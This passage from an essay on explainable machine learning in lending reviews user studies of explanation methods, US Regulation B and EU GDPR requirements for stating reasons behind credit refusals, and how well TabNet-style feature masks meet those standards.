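| Prototype | A similar case, with importance scores | +1.7 ± 10.1 | 4.20 |
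| Composite | All four together | +0.3 ± 10.3 | 5.10 |

Only LIME, which fits a linear formula to the network's outputs for similar rows, made a clear difference. Even this result could be luck. Hase and Bansal tested five types of explanation on two datasets, and LIME's result on the table had a p-value of 0.014. If none of the ten combinations had any effect, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about

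$$1-(1-0.014)^{10}\approx 0.13.$$

The margins for the other explanations are so wide that they may also help, or do some harm.

LIME provides signed weights, which a mask lacks. Anchor's output is closer to a list. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples from film reviews, Anchor explained a positive prediction by the word "bittersweet". The students then had to predict the output for a version in which "teary" replaced that word, so the explanation no longer applied. Similarly, a list of features that were enough to reject B no longer applies once one of their values changes.

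The ratings did not reliably show which explanations were useful. The composite explanation had the second-highest rating for the tabular data but hardly changed the students' accuracy. In the counterfactual task on the census data, an increase in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points, so ratings and accuracy may be unrelated. The 13 students who preferred InterpreTabNet's masks may not have understood the network any better with them.

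The same design could compare lists with written narratives. One group of loan officers would receive TabNet's list for each applicant, another GPT-4's paragraph about the same list, and a third neither. All three would predict TabNet's output after a value changes. Lukassen and colleagues tried something similar with stories about electricity use, but used language models as judges. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cautions that such judges can bypass the explanation. GPT-4 wrote a sensible account of the census data without any mask, so it could probably predict many of a network's outputs from general knowledge about income.

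### Data scientists who trusted the charts

In the earlier collection-letter example, a list of features was enough to expose an error in the data. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists find such errors in practice in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They planted problems in the Adult Census table and gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model, charts explaining it and questions about each problem. Six had an additive model with a curve for each feature, and five had SHAP charts for a model built from decision trees.

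| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| The model learned from 1994 data and may not suit today's incomes | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| For 10% of high earners, the age was replaced with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns contain the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours are in arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 of 11 |

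The participants found fewer than three of the six problems on average, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding one. The participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant noticed the strange effect of being 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A mask would have made this error harder to find, because it could show that age mattered but not that the effect was concentrated at 38.

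Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half received charts that swapped the most and least important features. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model about as ready for use. Across all groups, roughly two thirds of the participants considered it ready.

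Some people made up reasons for what they saw, much as GPT-4 did. One participant with a false chart wrote that a college education, full-time work, marriage and being white indicate a high income, "which makes actual sense". The plausibility of that explanation isn't evidence about the model. Participants with the additive model read their charts more accurately than those with SHAP and found the task less demanding, so the form of an explanation matters. The survey participants could not explore the data, and might have been more careful with a model they were responsible for.

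### The American standard: principal reasons

Applicant B is not a data scientist and can't run tests on the bank's network, but the law gives B some right to an explanation. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give reasons for a refusal, or to tell applicants that they can request them. According to *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official commentary, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. The bank can't just tell B that the application failed its internal standards or scored too low.

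The standard is otherwise modest. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the letter can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Such a letter resembles a feature list. But the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and the letter must include every principal one, even if the applicant wouldn't understand how it relates to credit risk.

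The commentary also describes acceptable ways to select the reasons, such as comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who barely passed. Suppose the pass mark is 125 and B has 88 points.

| Feature | B's points | Average of people who barely passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 5 | 40 | 35 |
| Savings | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| Income | 28 | 30 | 2 |
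| Years in job | 35 | 25 | −10 |

The letter would list missed payments and savings, but not years in the job, because those counted in B's favour. An additive model gives the points for such a table directly, but TabNet doesn't. Lenders may use other methods if the results are substantially similar.

The CFPB used to give specific guidance about AI. One circular, summarised in *CFPB Circular 2022-03* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, required lenders to give precise reasons even if their model was too complex for them to identify those reasons. In a later circular, the CFPB told lenders not to rely on the reasons in its sample forms if these didn't accurately describe the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The rule itself still applies, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* contains the requirements described above.

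In April 2026 the CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the agency now holds that the Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate. The summary mentions no change to the notice of reasons. The amendments took effect on July 21, according to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations have challenged them in court.

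The dispute affects how useful a feature list is. If a list contains years in the job, an auditor may suspect that the model uses it as a substitute for age, but under the new rule an unintended effect on older applicants would no longer be a violation. Such substitutes remain a concern. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The same month, the advocacy group Better Markets criticised another bank regulator's AI guidance for ignoring the risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

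### The European standard: procedure and principles

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the leading European case, in which an Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract for ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court asked the EU Court of Justice what that phrase means.

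The CJEU ruled on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, that the customer can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted by datenschutz notizen, a data protection blog). The explanation must be concise and intelligible. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it must also enable her to understand and challenge the decision. She must be able to tell which of her personal data the company used, according to the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority.

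This doesn't oblige the company to publish its algorithm. According to a case summary by the Data Protection Hub, the explanation replaces disclosure of the algorithm, with closed proceedings if trade secrets are at issue. The Court also suggested that a company could tell people how much a change in their data would have altered the result.

An American letter can just list "savings", but a European explanation has to give B some idea of how the bank used the savings to reach its decision.

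### How far a mask would meet these standards

| Requirement | Does a mask meet it? |
|---|---|
| US: specific factors | Yes, if the columns have clear names |
| US: factors that the lender actually considered | Not reliably, because an irrelevant feature can serve as a code |
| US: the main reasons against the applicant | No, because a mask doesn't show direction or size |
| US: no principal reason missing | Not if the mask omits a control feature |
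| EU: which personal data the program used | Only if the list includes everything that influenced the choice of features |
| EU: procedure and principles | No |
| EU: enough information to challenge the decision | In part, because B can correct a wrong value on the list |

These are inferences from the wording of the standards, and a court could judge a particular explanation differently. The most serious problem for an American bank is that a feature list can include features that counted in B's favour, and a letter that lists one of them gives a false reason.

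The bank could fill this gap by changing one of B's values at a time and rerunning its network. Suppose the bank rejects everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, B's risk is 60%, and people who barely pass are typically salaried, with no missed payments and savings of 4,000.

| Change | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | reject |
| Salaried instead of self-employed | 30% | approve |
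| No missed payments | 40% | approve |
| Savings of 4,000 | 45% | approve |
| Age 37 | 60% | reject |

An American letter based on these results would list employment first, even if the mask omitted it. This ranking resembles the CFPB's method, though the bank would have to check that the two usually give similar results. B could also use the table to learn how different data would have changed the decision, as the EU Court suggested. But the reruns don't describe the network's procedure. SUWR would come closer, because the bank could truthfully say that SUWR read employment first and then selected missed payments and savings. The bank would still have to explain how the predictor combined these features.

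From January 1, 2027, a new Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection. On a literal reading, a bank that uses TabNet would have to show B all six values, because TabNet's unmasked first pass processes every column. A bank that uses SUWR could show only the three that SUWR revealed.
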